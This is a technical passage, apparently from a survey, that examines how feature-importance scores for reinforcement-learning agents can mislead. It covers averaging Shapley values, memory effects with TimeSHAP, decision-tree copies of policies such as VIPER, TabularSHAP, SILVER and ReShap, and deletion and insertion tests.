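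In the road-sign example, the vehicle turns right at the first junction and left at the second. The direction feature's score for turning left is −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second, so its signed mean is 0 and its mean absolute value is 0.25.

Beechey and colleagues prove the stronger result that the visit-weighted signed mean is zero for each feature separately. Their proof uses the fact that the average of a conditional average is the overall average. When the agent sees only some of the features, it takes action a too often in some states and too rarely in others, but these errors cancel on average. The average probability of the action is therefore the same for every set of visible features, so revealing one more feature changes the action's probability by zero on average.

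The paper also describes an agent that moves clockwise around a grid of four squares, each with a different number. Squares 3 and 4 are both green, and the other two each have their own colour. The paper gives the scores for squares 1 and 3, and the same calculation gives the others.

| Square | Action taken | Number's score for north | Colour's score for north | Number's score for the action taken | Colour's score for the action taken |
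|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | South | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | North | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 4 | West | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Signed mean | | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.313 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The signed means for going north suggest that neither feature matters, although the agent could not find its way without them.

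Switching to marginal Shapley values doesn't help if the replacement values come from the same distribution of states that we average over. Suppose we keep one group of features from a random state and take the rest from another random state. Averaged over all pairs of states, this gives the same result as replacing the group and keeping the rest, because the two states just swap roles. A feature's average contribution in one order of revealing the features therefore cancels its average contribution in the reverse order.

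Scores for the predicted return cancel in the same way as scores for a fixed action. Scores for the actual return generally don't, because their baseline is the return of an agent that acts without seeing the features, not an average over the visited states. Beechey and colleagues say it remains unclear whether averaging these scores gives useful insight.

The cancellation also disappears if we score the action that the agent takes at each step, as the last two columns of the table show. For a policy that always picks the same action in the same state, the features' averages then add up to

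1 − Σ qₐ²

where qₐ is the share of steps on which the agent takes action a. On the grid, each of the four actions has a share of 0.25, so the total is 0.75. A lander that fires its main engine on 90% of steps and does nothing on the rest has a total of only 0.18. Comparing the size of these averages between two agents can therefore be misleading, because the agent with more varied actions has more credit to share out.

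Beechey and colleagues consider a similar average over actions within a single state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and say that its interpretation is unclear too. But if we also average over the visited states, the result is each feature's share of the reduction in squared error when an observer uses the features to guess the policy's action probabilities. This share can't be negative, since an extra feature never makes the best possible guess worse on average. Like other conditional scores, it measures how much a feature tells the observer about those probabilities, not how much the feature influences them.

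### Averaging over chosen states

Cancellation depends on averaging over everything the policy does, so another solution is to average over fewer states. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose doing this by defining a behaviour as any number calculated from a policy's action probabilities, usually by averaging over a fixed set of observations. For tailgating, for example, they take states in which the vehicle ahead is close and average the probability that the car doesn't slow down. They suggest using Shapley values to divide this number among the features, but have not implemented the idea.

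One of their examples is a music recommender that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of user queries. Each choice may be reasonable on its own, but the 10% rate needs explaining.

The proposed method gives every feature a score of zero if the set of observations consists of all the queries the system receives. Suppose the system plays a song for half of its users under 20, who make up a fifth of all users, and never for anyone else. The overall rate is then 10%, and hiding a feature changes which users hear the song but not that rate. If age is the only relevant feature, it scores 0.4 for each young user and −0.1 for each older one, so the average over all users is zero. The average over the young users alone is 0.4, which is much more informative.

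It can be hard to know which states to include. Rachum and colleagues point out that one policy may start to overtake when it is 20 metres behind another car, and a second policy when it is 10 metres behind. A measure based on states at 20 metres would then wrongly suggest that the second policy rarely overtakes. They also warn against including states that a policy never visits, since its actions there may be arbitrary.

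### Rare but decisive features

Mean absolute values avoid cancellation, but they can make a feature look unimportant just because the policy rarely depends on it. A feature that scores 0.9 on 2 of 200 steps and zero on the rest averages 0.009. A feature that scores 0.1 on every step averages about eleven times as much, even though the first feature may be what stops the lander from crashing.

Beechey and colleagues (2023) have a similar contrast in mind. An autonomous car may depend heavily on seeing a pedestrian or an approaching ambulance in a few states, while road markings help it in many. A road authority deciding which part of the road system to improve might want each feature's average importance. A safety inspector would want to know about the pedestrian, and an average over ordinary driving could easily suggest that the car hardly relies on seeing pedestrians.

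Reporting the highest score alongside the average helps, although a single badly estimated score can then put a feature at the top of the list. The other option is to give more weight to the states where more is at stake. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks clips of an agent's behaviour to show to people, has a simple formula for this, as Milani and colleagues describe:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

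HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips using the gap between the best and worst Q-values in a state, but the gap can also serve as a weight for importance scores. If the gap is 100 on the two decisive steps and 1 on the other 198, weighting raises the rare feature's average from 0.009 to 0.45, while the other feature stays at 0.1. If the gap on the decisive steps is only 10, the rare feature gets 0.08 and still ranks below the other feature.

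A wide gap doesn't always mean that the agent faces a difficult choice. If three actions have a Q-value of 100 and the fourth has a Q-value of 0, the gap is 100, but a feature that only makes the agent prefer one of the three good actions to another has no effect on the expected return. The weighted average would still give that feature a lot of credit. VIPER, a method for training decision trees to copy policies, chooses which states to train on using V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the same gap if the agent always takes the best action, and so has the same weakness. The difference between the two best Q-values measures how much the agent loses by taking its second choice, but in the example above it would be zero even if a feature were keeping the agent from taking the fourth action.

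Some evidence suggests that selecting states by their importance helps people understand agents. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, showed people clips of agents playing Pacman and asked them to compare the agents and describe their strategies. Participants did significantly better when a version of HIGHLIGHTS had chosen the clips than when the clips were random. Adding saliency maps didn't significantly improve performance in most cases. However, they didn't test whether weighting importance scores by the gap makes the scores more faithful.

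The gap between the best and worst Q-values also doesn't reflect danger that builds up slowly. If a lander fails to correct its tilt at one step, its normal policy can usually do so at the next, so the gap may be small at every step even though a lander that never corrects its tilt will crash.

### A feature's effect on later states

Scores for the chosen action compare what the policy does in a state with what it would do there if some features were hidden or different. The states come from running the unaltered policy, so an average of these scores cannot include the states that the agent would have reached if a feature had been missing throughout the episode.

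SVERL's scores for the return include a changed action's effects through the end of the episode, but they hide features only in the state being explained. Suppose the lander has ten chances to correct a sideways drift and needs to take only one of them. Hiding the drift at any single step doesn't change the return, so drift scores zero at every step and on average, even though hiding it at all ten steps causes a crash. This is the same kind of redundancy as between the arrow and the distance, except that the backup here is a later reading of the same feature.

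Beechey and colleagues therefore also defined a global version in 2023, which hides the features in every state and measures the return of the resulting policy. Hiding them in every state can make a large difference in the road-sign example if the vehicle turns at random without its arrow and both roads from the first junction lead to a second junction where a wrong turn ends the episode.

| Starting point | Return with the arrow visible | Return with it hidden at this junction only | Return with it hidden from here on |
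|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Second junction | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The distance has no effect here, so the arrow's score is the fall in the return. If we hide the arrow at one junction at a time, it scores 0 at the first and 5 at the second, for an average of 2.5. If we hide it from each junction onwards, it scores 5 at both.

Beechey and colleagues average the global scores over all states, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. In a small grid where the agent should move east from one square and north from the others, the average is 1.43 for the x coordinate and 0.64 for y. They had expected x to score higher, because knowing x alone is enough to identify the right move more often than knowing y alone.

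This average is higher for features that matter late in an episode. Suppose hiding a lander's height loses 100 points at step 10 of a 200-step episode, hiding leg contact loses 100 points at step 190, and neither matters at any other step. The loss from hiding height is still to come in only the first 10 states, so height averages 5. The loss from hiding leg contact is still to come in the first 190 states, so leg contact averages 95. If the losses were measured only from the start of the episode, both features would score 100.

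Beechey and colleagues argue against averaging over starting states alone, because it would overemphasize those states and is less useful for tasks that never end. But measuring from the start seems better for a task with a clear beginning and end, because it counts each loss once.

Hiding a feature throughout an episode also has a practical problem. An agent that can't see its tilt may soon reach a combination of height and speed that the original policy never produced. SVERL then has no matching states to average over, so we have to assume something about what the agent does, and the return may depend heavily on that assumption.

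Rachum and colleagues note that the global scores can give zero to a feature that is deeply involved in how the environment works, if knowing it doesn't help the agent make better decisions. Wind might blow a lander off course in every episode, but if the best action is the same whatever the wind, knowing the wind doesn't change the return, and the wind reading gets a score of zero. That score is correct as a measure of whether the agent needs the reading, but it doesn't measure how much the wind affects the lander.

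One can also assign importance to stretches of behaviour instead of features. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, studied simulated robots with two goals, such as moving fast and saving energy. They cut recordings of a trained policy into pieces of 20 steps and grouped similar pieces. They then trained one new policy on all the recordings and others that each left out one group, and compared the returns for each goal. The comparison can show that a certain kind of movement increases speed but uses more energy. It includes delayed effects because the new policies run for whole episodes.

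However, the comparison is between new policies trained on recordings of the original, so it shows what a policy can learn from those movements, not which inputs the original policy uses to choose them. Rajapakse and colleagues also caution that if leaving out a group makes the robot worse at both goals, the reason may just be poorer training data.

### Information held in memory

Policies with memory raise another problem, because an input can affect actions long after it disappears. For example, an agent might see a red or green light at step 1 of a corridor, walk straight ahead and have to turn at step 10. It turns left if the light was red and right if it was green. The correct turn earns 10 points and the wrong turn earns nothing. If the agent never saw the light, it turns at random.

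| Method | Light's score |
|---|---|
| Hide the light at each step without changing the memory, measure the change in the action, and average over ten steps | 0 |
| Hide the light from the choice of action at step 1 but let it enter the memory, and measure the return | 0 |
| Hide the light for the whole episode, including from the memory, and measure the return | 5 points |
| Replace the light in the record of past inputs, and measure the probability of the turn at step 10 | 0.5 |

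Averaging the scores for single steps can give zero importance to a feature that decides whether the agent succeeds. For example, an agent may see a coloured light at step 1 and need its colour to choose correctly at step 10. The light scores zero at step 1 because the agent walks ahead whatever the colour, and zero at step 10 because the colour is by then only in the agent's memory. The importance scores for the StarCraft agents with recurrent trees had this problem because they omitted the memory's weights.

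*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of the kind in the last row for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The method changes past inputs and runs the network again on the altered sequence, so that the memory changes too. The paper also considers two other ways to treat the memory. Freezing it and changing only the current input gives that input all the credit. Treating the whole memory as a single extra feature shows that the past matters, but not which part of it.

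TimeSHAP arranges the inputs in a table with one row per feature and one column per time step. It hides values by replacing them with the features' averages in the training data. Hiding a column removes everything that happened at one step, while hiding a row removes one feature from the entire sequence. TimeSHAP estimates Shapley values for the columns or rows by hiding many different combinations of them and fitting a linear formula to the network's outputs, weighted so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. It can also score single cells, such as the amount of one particular payment.

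Long sequences have too many combinations of events to test, so TimeSHAP merges older events into one. To choose which events to merge, it splits the sequence into an older and a newer part and calculates the exact Shapley value of each, which takes only four combinations. It starts with only the latest event in the newer part and moves the split back until the older part's score falls below a threshold. Like a signed mean, this score can hide effects that cancel out. If one old event raises the output by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, their combined score can be close to zero, and TimeSHAP will merge them even though both matter.

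Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a network that detects stolen bank accounts from sequences of logins, payments and changes to account settings. With the threshold they chose, merging old events reduced the median sequence length from about 139 events to 14 and raised the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation from 10% to 58%. Merging also made the scores more stable, reducing their standard deviation over ten runs from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean. That is still a large spread, although scores close to zero can inflate this ratio.

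On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the network's score and earlier events for 59%. A method that froze the memory would have attributed the whole score to the latest event. In one sequence, the network gave a fraud score of 0.84 to a payment that contributed only 0.001 to that score. A change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and a payment had followed that change, which is a well-known pattern in account theft, so the network had apparently detected the fraud before the latest payment.

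The results also show how an average can hide inputs that matter only occasionally. Events more than five steps back had an average contribution of about zero, but in a significant number of sequences, events between 5 and 20 steps back contributed a lot. Shortening the network's history based on the average would have removed information it needed in those sequences.

Most of the evidence that TimeSHAP's scores are right concerns their plausibility. Fraud analysts recognised the patterns it highlighted, but Bento and colleagues didn't check whether the scores predict the network's response to other edits. The notably high scores for the client's age did lead to a useful discovery, as a later audit found that the network wrongly flagged older clients more often. This is consistent with the network relying on age, but it could also have treated older clients differently because of other features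 related to age.

A TimeSHAP score of zero can also be ambiguous. Two features scored zero in every sequence, and each had the same value throughout the data. Replacing such a feature with its average changes nothing, so its score would be zero even if a different value would greatly change the network's output.

TimeSHAP explains one output at a time, but an agent acts at every step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024), a study of intensive-care patients, extends the method to networks that make a prediction at each step, and explains each prediction using all the inputs up to that point. A 200-step lander episode would have 20,100 pairs of an action and an input step, or 160,800 scores if we also separate the eight features. We would then have to average these too. In the corridor, averaging over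 the ten actions would reduce the light's score of 0.5 for the turn to 0.05.

The bank's network also differs from an agent in that its outputs don't determine the events it sees next. An agent can therefore store information in its surroundings. Suppose the agent in the corridor moves to the left wall when it sees a red light and to the right wall when it sees a green one, and at step 10 it turns towards the nearest wall. If we replace the light in the record but leave the later positions as they were, the agent still turns the same way, so the light scores zero and the positions get the credit. This is correct for the final decision, which depends only on the agent's position. To find out that the light determined that position, we have to rerun the episode from the first step with the light hidden.

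## Does a tree trained to copy a policy show what the policy uses?

A neural policy has no decision path to read, so many researchers train a decision tree to copy it and then explain the tree. In the earlier driving example, a copy that braked for red vehicles chose the right action in 95% of states while depending on the wrong feature. Even a copy with an accuracy of 98% or 100% can depend on the wrong features.

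### How to copy a policy

The simplest way to make a surrogate is to run the policy, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and train a tree to predict the actions from the states. This works badly for agents because the recordings contain only states that the original policy reaches. If a tree trained to copy a lander's policy fires a side engine slightly too late, the craft tilts further than it ever did under the original policy, and the tree has no examples of what to do at that angle.

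*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes DAGGER, an older algorithm that deals with this by collecting new runs with the current copy and retraining on all the data so far. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, adds information about which states matter most:

1. Run the original policy for a few episodes and record each state with the action taken.
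2. Draw a sample of the recorded states, favouring those where the worst action would cost the most return, and train a tree on it.
3. Run the tree, and label every state it visits with the action that the original policy would take there.
4. Add these states to the recordings and go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

In the Atari game Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 episodes each and produced a 769-node tree that won every point, as the original network did. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Even the smaller tree is hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always list the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that nobody can work through a deep tree by hand.

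VIPER's sampling also affects any importance scores computed from the tree. The Saabas method and TreeSHAP both use the number of training examples that went down each branch. With VIPER, those examples include states that only the copies visited, and high-stakes states appear more often than they do in an episode.

Bastani and colleagues built VIPER to produce a policy whose safety they could prove mathematically, and they meant the tree to replace the network, not explain it. Their experiments show why the tree can be a poor guide to the network. In Pong, the network's input was the screen, while the tree received a short list of numbers such as the ball's position and velocity. Velocity could therefore score high in the tree even if the network never computes it.

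In a simpler version of Pong, both the network and a 31-node tree averaged the maximum score of 250 over 50 runs. Those runs didn't reveal a flaw in the tree that a verification program later found. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The network didn't have this flaw, although Bastani and colleagues couldn't rule out others.

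A more accurate surrogate can earn a lower return. Bastani and colleagues describe a corridor where the best policy walks left for several squares and then turns down to collect a prize, while a slightly smaller prize lies at the far right. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the policy everywhere on the policy's route except at the turn but earns nothing, whereas one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full prize.

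### Two perfect copies of one policy

Suppose a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with both a radar and a camera, and its policy brakes when the average of the two readings is below 20 metres. In ordinary driving the readings are always equal, so a tree that tests only the radar copies the policy perfectly, as does one that tests only the camera.

| Radar (metres) | Camera (metres) | Original policy | Radar tree | Camera tree |
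|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| 30 | 30 | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| 25 | 5 | Brakes | Drives on | Brakes |
| 100 | 10 | Drives on | Drives on | Brakes |

Both trees have a surrogate accuracy of 100% on any recording of ordinary driving, but one assigns all the importance to the radar and the other assigns it all to the camera. Neither predicts what the car will do when a sensor fails, which is probably when someone would most want a prediction.

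More driving data won't help, and neither will VIPER's repeated collection, because the copies drive in the same world, where the two readings always agree. Averaging over many copies can't distinguish this policy from one that reads only the radar, because both would produce exactly the same recordings and the same copies. If the training algorithm breaks ties at random, the average gives each sensor about half the credit in both cases, which is right for this policy but wrong for the radar-only one.

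Importance scores can be stable across retrained copies and still be wrong. An algorithm that always breaks ties in favour of whichever feature comes first in the list, for example, will produce the same tree with the same wrong scores every time.

It does help to run the original policy on states where the readings differ, such as 25 and 5 metres, and add the results to the training data. The radar tree would then no longer fit. The dispute about marginal and conditional Shapley values applies here too, since the policy's behaviour in states that never occur may mean little. But disagreement between redundant sensors is a realistic fault, so it is well worth testing.

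### Soft trees that agree on actions but not on importance

To see how much copies differ in practice, Ding and colleagues copied agents for LunarLander and CartPole, a task where a cart balances a pole by moving left or right. The agents were hand-written rules, not neural networks, and the researchers collected 10,000 episodes of states and actions from each. Unusually, the LunarLander rule can itself be written as a decision tree, so one can compare its copies with the actual reasons for the agent's choices.

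Ding and colleagues trained three soft trees of depth 5 on LunarLander with identical settings. The trees matched the source agent's action in 95.88%, 97.93% and 97.79% of cases, so any two of them must agree in well over 90%. They then computed importance scores for all three trees on the same recorded episode of the source agent, so differences in the scores could not come from the trees steering the lander into different states. The scores still differed considerably between the trees, whether they were calculated as the plain sum of weights along the path, the confidence-weighted sum or the gradient.

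Another comparison used trees of depths 3, 5 and 7, with accuracies of 87.35%, 95.23% and 97.50%. Their scores, computed with the plain sum, differed visibly from each other and from those of the source tree. This is weaker evidence because each tree was run in its own episode. The episodes began from the same random seed, but once two trees' actions differ, so do the states they reach.

Rewriting a tree without changing its behaviour can change both its plain and confidence-weighted sums, so two retrained trees could get different sums even if they depended on the features in the same way. The gradient doesn't have this problem, so the differences under the gradient are the most informative, though some of the variation may come from how sharply each tree switches between branches.

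Ding and colleagues also compared the weights themselves. They normalised them, matched each set with its closest counterpart in the other group of trees, summed the absolute differences and averaged the results. In the table, a cascading tree of depth 2+2 has two levels that compute intermediate features and two that choose the action.

| Copies | Task | Distance to other copies | Distance to random trees | Distance to source tree |
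|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, depth 4 | LunarLander | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Cascading, depth 2+2 | LunarLander | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Cascading, depth 3+3 | LunarLander | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Soft, depth 3 | CartPole | 0.21 | 0.90 | Not measured |
| Cascading, depth 1+2 | CartPole | 0.07 | 1.05 | Not measured |
| Cascading, depth 2+2 | CartPole | 0.19 | 1.03 | Not measured |

The distances from the copies to the source seem more worrying than the distances between copies, which Ding and colleagues emphasise. The soft trees for LunarLander were much closer to one another than to the agent they copied, and only slightly closer to that agent than to random trees. The deeper cascading trees were no closer to the source than to random ones. So the copies have something in common that doesn't come from the source tree's weights, and making them more stable might only make them more alike in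 that respect.

Still, the distance compares weights, not behaviour. It could be large even if the copy computes nearly the same function as the source, because the copy may arrange its tests differently. A more informative comparison would change one feature at a time and count how often the copy and the source respond the same way. This would have been easy with a hand-written source agent.

### What happens when the nodes are simplified

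Because the weighted sums in a soft tree are hard to read, Ding and colleagues tried turning each node into an ordinary threshold test by keeping only the feature with the largest weight. On CartPole, this cut the accuracy of the soft trees from about 94% to 50%, which is about as good as guessing between the two possible actions. The average return fell from the maximum of 500 to about 40.

On LunarLander, the accuracy of depth-5 soft trees fell from 87.6% to 51.6%, and their average return fell from 191 to −94. Cascading trees did better on CartPole, where a tree of depth 2+1 kept 89.0% accuracy and a perfect return, but on LunarLander the best simplified cascading trees matched the source in only about 65% of states.

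The collapse is a reason not to interpret a soft tree by its largest weights alone. One known rule for CartPole pushes right if 3θ + θ̇ is above zero and left otherwise, where θ is the pole's angle and θ̇ is how fast the angle changes. If the pole leans right by 0.05 but is swinging left at 0.5, the sum is −0.35 and the rule pushes left. A simplified rule that keeps only the angle, which has the largest weight, pushes right because it ignores the swing.

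The way they simplified the nodes may have caused some of the collapse. Their formula selects the largest weight, not the largest absolute value, so as written it would ignore a strong negative weight in favour of a weak positive one. In any case, the experiment is about simplified trees, so it doesn't show that the original soft trees were poor copies.

Ding and colleagues conclude that copying an agent into this kind of tree is "not suitable for interpreting the original RL agent". Their evidence is fairly thin. They compared importance scores across three trees and one episode, and judged the differences by looking at plots, without measuring how large they were or how often the ranking of features changed. The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile, since the main results give 87.6% for soft trees of depth 5 on LunarLander, while the three trees in the stability test reached 96%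 to 98%.

The study shows that if three copies of one agent give clearly different scores for the same decisions, at most one set of scores can be right about the agent, and accuracy doesn't tell us which. We can't tell from these experiments how often this happens with copies of neural policies or with ordinary trees, but the case of the two sensors shows that it can happen with any kind of copy.

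### TabularSHAP and a bug in a fighting game

The best argument for surrogates is that they can be fast and useful. Xiong and colleagues at the game company NetEase developed TabularSHAP for agents whose state is a list of numbers. It records the agent's states and actions, trains an ensemble of trees to predict the actions, and explains the ensemble with TreeSHAP. For a basketball game with 520 state features, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per decision, while LIME and one of the gradient methods took around 10. It also did well on some of the measures in their benchmark.

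Using an ensemble makes the copy more accurate, and TreeSHAP avoids the trouble with signs and units. However, TabularSHAP uses only the recorded states and actions and never runs the policy on other states, so it can't distinguish the policy that averages the two sensors from one that reads only the radar.

Xiong and colleagues used it to study computer-controlled fighters in the game Naraka: Bladepoint. Expert players follow a basic attack with a skill called ShengLong, but the bots tended to attack twice before using it. The developers first checked which features generally led the bots to use ShengLong. The top five included whether the skill was available, the bot's own health and whether the opponent was on the ground, all of which made sense to them.

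They then examined an episode in which a bot attacked at steps 10 and 11 and used ShengLong at step 12. According to the scores for step 11, the bot did not use the skill at that step mainly because the game listed it as unavailable. The listing was wrong because of a bug in the game's interface, which did not register that the bot was still on the ground after an attack. Once the developers fixed the bug, the bots learned the expert sequence.

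This is a good example of how to use a surrogate. The developers used the scores to identify a possible cause, looked for it in the game's code, and made a fix that had the expected result. If the scores had pointed to the wrong cause, the developers would have lost some time but caught the mistake when they checked.

This case is weaker as evidence of faithfulness. Any competent fighter avoids a skill that the game marks as unavailable, so almost any accurate copy would have picked out this feature. The bots also learned the new sequence after the fix, so the developers didn't change only the availability value and observe how the same policy responded. And we can't tell from a single success how many other explanations misled developers about where to look.

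### From SILVER to ReShap

TabularSHAP copies the policy and then scores the features in the copy. In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) present a method called SILVER, which instead computes Shapley values for the policy first and uses them to build the copy. They trained networks with three common reinforcement-learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) on CartPole and on MountainCar, where a car must gain enough momentum to climb out of a valley.

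SILVER lists the Shapley values of all features in each recorded state and groups states with similar lists, forming as many groups as there are actions. It then looks for states about halfway between two groups, where the policy should be undecided, and fits a straight boundary through them. For the PPO agent on CartPole, the result was

f = −0.193x − 0.523ẋ − θ − θ̇ + 0.0014

where x is the cart's position and ẋ its velocity. The copy pushes left if f is positive and right otherwise.

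The Shapley values may contribute less to this than they seem to. In each state, they add up to the policy's output minus its average output. If left is 0, right is 1 and the policy chooses both equally often, they add up to −0.5 when the policy goes left and 0.5 when it goes right. The sum therefore identifies the action, so grouping states by their Shapley values may largely amount to grouping them by action, and the recordings already contain the actions.

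All three CartPole copies got the maximum return of 500 in 10 test episodes. On MountainCar, the copies of the PPO and A2C agents did better than the originals. Li and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one if the goal is a simple policy that works. But it is a bad sign for an explanation, because a copy that outperforms its original must act differently somewhere, unless it had luckier starting positions.

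A good return is also very weak evidence of which features matter in CartPole. SILVER's rule gives the pole's angle and its rate of change equal weight. The rule that *ReShap* later derived for a PPO agent gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight and performs about as well. In a version of the task where the cart also had to move right, Bastani and colleagues kept the pole up with a tree that contained a single test and so used only one of the four features. These copies come from different trained networks and needn't agree, but they show that policies can balance the pole while weighting the features quite differently.

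Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended SILVER to Atari games with more actions. A boundary state, which lies between several groups of Shapley values, could belong to any of several actions, so they ran the policy on each one and labelled it with the action the policy took. They fitted their surrogates to only 36 labelled states for MsPacman, which has 9 actions, and 153 for RoadRunner, which has 18.

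Accuracy was again a poor guide to return. One surrogate agreed with its MsPacman policy in 82.9% of states but performed poorly, while a tree that agreed with its RoadRunner policy in only 54.7% of states did better than the original. Qian and colleagues rightly say that agreement doesn't measure how well a surrogate plays. It matters more here that a high return is also no reason to think that a surrogate explains its policy.

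ReShap drops the search for boundary states. It records 1,000 episodes of each policy and trains a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression on all the recorded states and actions. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe which features the policy depends on. The surrogate models and the Shapley values are therefore separate explanations of the same policy.

In MsPacman, the trees matched the returns of the DQN and PPO agents almost exactly, and in RoadRunner they reached 98.9% and 102.7% of the original policies' returns. The LunarLander results varied much more. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original policy's.

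| Original policy | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |

The linear regression fails because it predicts an action's number. Firing the left engine is action 1, the main engine 2 and the right engine 3, so when left and right are equally plausible, the regression predicts 2, the main engine.

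For the DQN agent, the decision tree agreed with the policy in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%. Yet the tree earned less than half the policy's return and the logistic regression nearly twice as much. ReShap treats return as the main measure of a surrogate and agreement as a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a policy to deploy, but agreement should come first when explaining the original policy. Neither agreement rate would justify much confidence here, since even the tree chose a different action in more than a fifth of states.

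The Shapley values and the surrogates can also rank features differently. Vertical velocity had the highest average Shapley value for all three LunarLander policies, but in the linear surrogate of the DQN policy it has the smallest weight of the eight features (−0.029). That surrogate copies the policy very poorly, so the Shapley values are more credible, but a reader who saw only its formula would conclude that the policy hardly uses vertical velocity.

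The A2C agents for the two Atari games each took the same action in every recorded state (173,506 states in MsPacman and 278,159 in RoadRunner). The trees shrank to a single leaf and copied the policies perfectly. The SHAP scores were negligible, as expected, because each policy's output hardly differed from its average. These scores correctly show that no feature changed the action in the recorded states, but they don't show why the policy came to take that action or whether it would take another in an unfamiliar state.

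ReShap also includes a study with 50 participants, up from 30 in the earlier work by Qian and colleagues. Participants received a decision tree for MsPacman and the feature values of four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The study recorded their answers, their response times and their trust in the tree on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions seem to be for the earlier paper's tree, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which that tree tests. ReShap's worked example for its own tree tests features 13, 7 and 11.

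Either way, the study measures whether people can follow a tree. The correct answer to each question is the tree's action, so participants could get everything right even if the tree were a bad copy of the policy. They could also follow the tree without understanding the game, because the 16 features are outputs of a neural network and have no known meaning. For LunarLander, the features are meaningful, but the printed trees stop at depth 3, while the reported results are for the full trees.

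### Using the tree as the policy

One way to avoid the gap between copy and original is to train a network, copy it into a tree and deploy the tree, as Bastani and colleagues intended. When they found the flaw in their Pong tree, they added a test at the top that chose a safer action in the problem states, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. It did not matter whether the network had the same flaw, because the tree would make the decisions.

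Ding and colleagues trained soft and cascading trees directly by reinforcement learning, instead of having them copy a policy, on CartPole, LunarLander and MountainCar. The cascading trees generally learned faster and performed better than the soft ones. They did not always learn as fast as a neural network with at least six times as many parameters. On CartPole, a cascading tree gave much more weight to the pole's angle (θ) and its rate of change (θ̇) than to the cart's position and velocity. Its decisions came close to the known rule based on 3θ + θ̇.

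If two training runs produce such trees with different importance scores, both sets of scores may be right, because the trees are different policies. When two trees copy the same policy, different scores mean that at least one set is wrong.

But training the tree directly doesn't settle how to score its features. The small soft tree in the earlier example was itself the policy, yet one of its three path scores ranked speed first, another ranked tilt first, and the third ranked neither first.

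## What do tests that hide or restore features show?

No one knows the correct importance scores for a neural policy, so researchers usually test scores by running the policy on altered inputs. If the scores are faithful, hiding high-scoring features should change the policy's output much more than hiding low-scoring ones. These tests require few resources and no human judges. Huber and colleagues think they are needed alongside studies with people, which may measure only how convincing an explanation looks.

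The results of these tests depend on what replaces a hidden feature and which of the policy's outputs is measured, so they are harder to interpret than they seem. A method can score best on one test and rank the features in reverse order of importance on another.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test hides the features one after another, starting with the most important, and records the policy's output after each step. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the features in the same order. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) spells out both procedures for agents that see images. A mask m contains a 1 for every visible pixel and a 0 for every hidden one, and the policy receives

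s ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m)

where s is the state, r is a reference value chosen for each environment, and ⊙ again multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the area under the curve of outputs, which is roughly the average output over all steps. A good ranking gives a large area for insertion and a small one for deletion.

Suppose a lander fires its main engine with probability 0.9 when given its speed and height, 0.8 when given only speed, 0.2 when given only height, and 0.1 when given neither. Tilt has no effect. If an explanation ranks the features as speed, height, tilt, the insertion curve is 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 (average 0.87) and the deletion curve is 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 (average 0.13). The reverse ranking gives averages of 0.40 for insertion and 0.60 for deletion.

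Both curves depend only on the order of the features, so scores of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.01 produce the same curves as 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. A reader would draw quite different conclusions about height from the two sets.

Each test also misses mistakes that the other catches. Suppose an engine fires only if the craft is both falling fast and near the ground, and an explanation ranks speed first but wrongly ranks tilt above height. The deletion curve is as good as for the correct ranking, because hiding speed is enough to stop the engine. The insertion curve is worse, because the engine stays off until height is restored. For the vehicle that turns right if it sees either a right arrow or "10 miles", only the deletion curve can show whether the explanation ranked the distance too low, because restoring the arrow is enough to produce the turn.

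*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that the two areas carry the same information when both tests use the same replacement and, by the paper's formula, the deletion test removes the least important features first. The model then receives the same partly hidden inputs in both tests, but in the opposite order. The usual deletion test removes the most important features first, so it leaves different features visible and can give a different result.

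### Five methods on four Atari games

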